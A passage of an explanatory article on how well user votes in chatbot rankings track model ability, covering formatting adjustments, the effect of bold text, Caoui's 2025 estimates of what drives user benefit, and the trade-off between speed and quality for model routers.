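But adjusting the rankings didn't bring them closer to tests of ability. The raw ranking's correlation with a broad index of such tests was 0.72. It was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that better models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some of the real difference in quality.

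Bold text also mattered much less in votes cast after several exchanges, where the same difference was associated with only 3% higher odds. People chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may not have caused the drop. Still, a router that learns only from reactions to first answers may give too much weight to appearance.

Overall, users' votes reflect models' ability. Caoui (2025) estimates in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the benefit users gained from new models between July 2024 and July 2025. The share was 71% for coding, while tone, readability and formatting accounted for about 44% of the benefit for practical advice. Ratings are therefore probably a better guide to quality for some kinds of request than for others.

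Caoui also finds that voters liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores, and attributes this to the reasoning models' slower answers. A fast answer saves time, so these voters, like the ChatGPT users who preferred quick replies, weren't necessarily making a mistake. Whether a router should reward speed depends on what the request is for. A hasty answer probably does little harm to someone choosing a film, but it could seriously harm someone checking the dose of a medicine, even if they were satisfied with it at the time.
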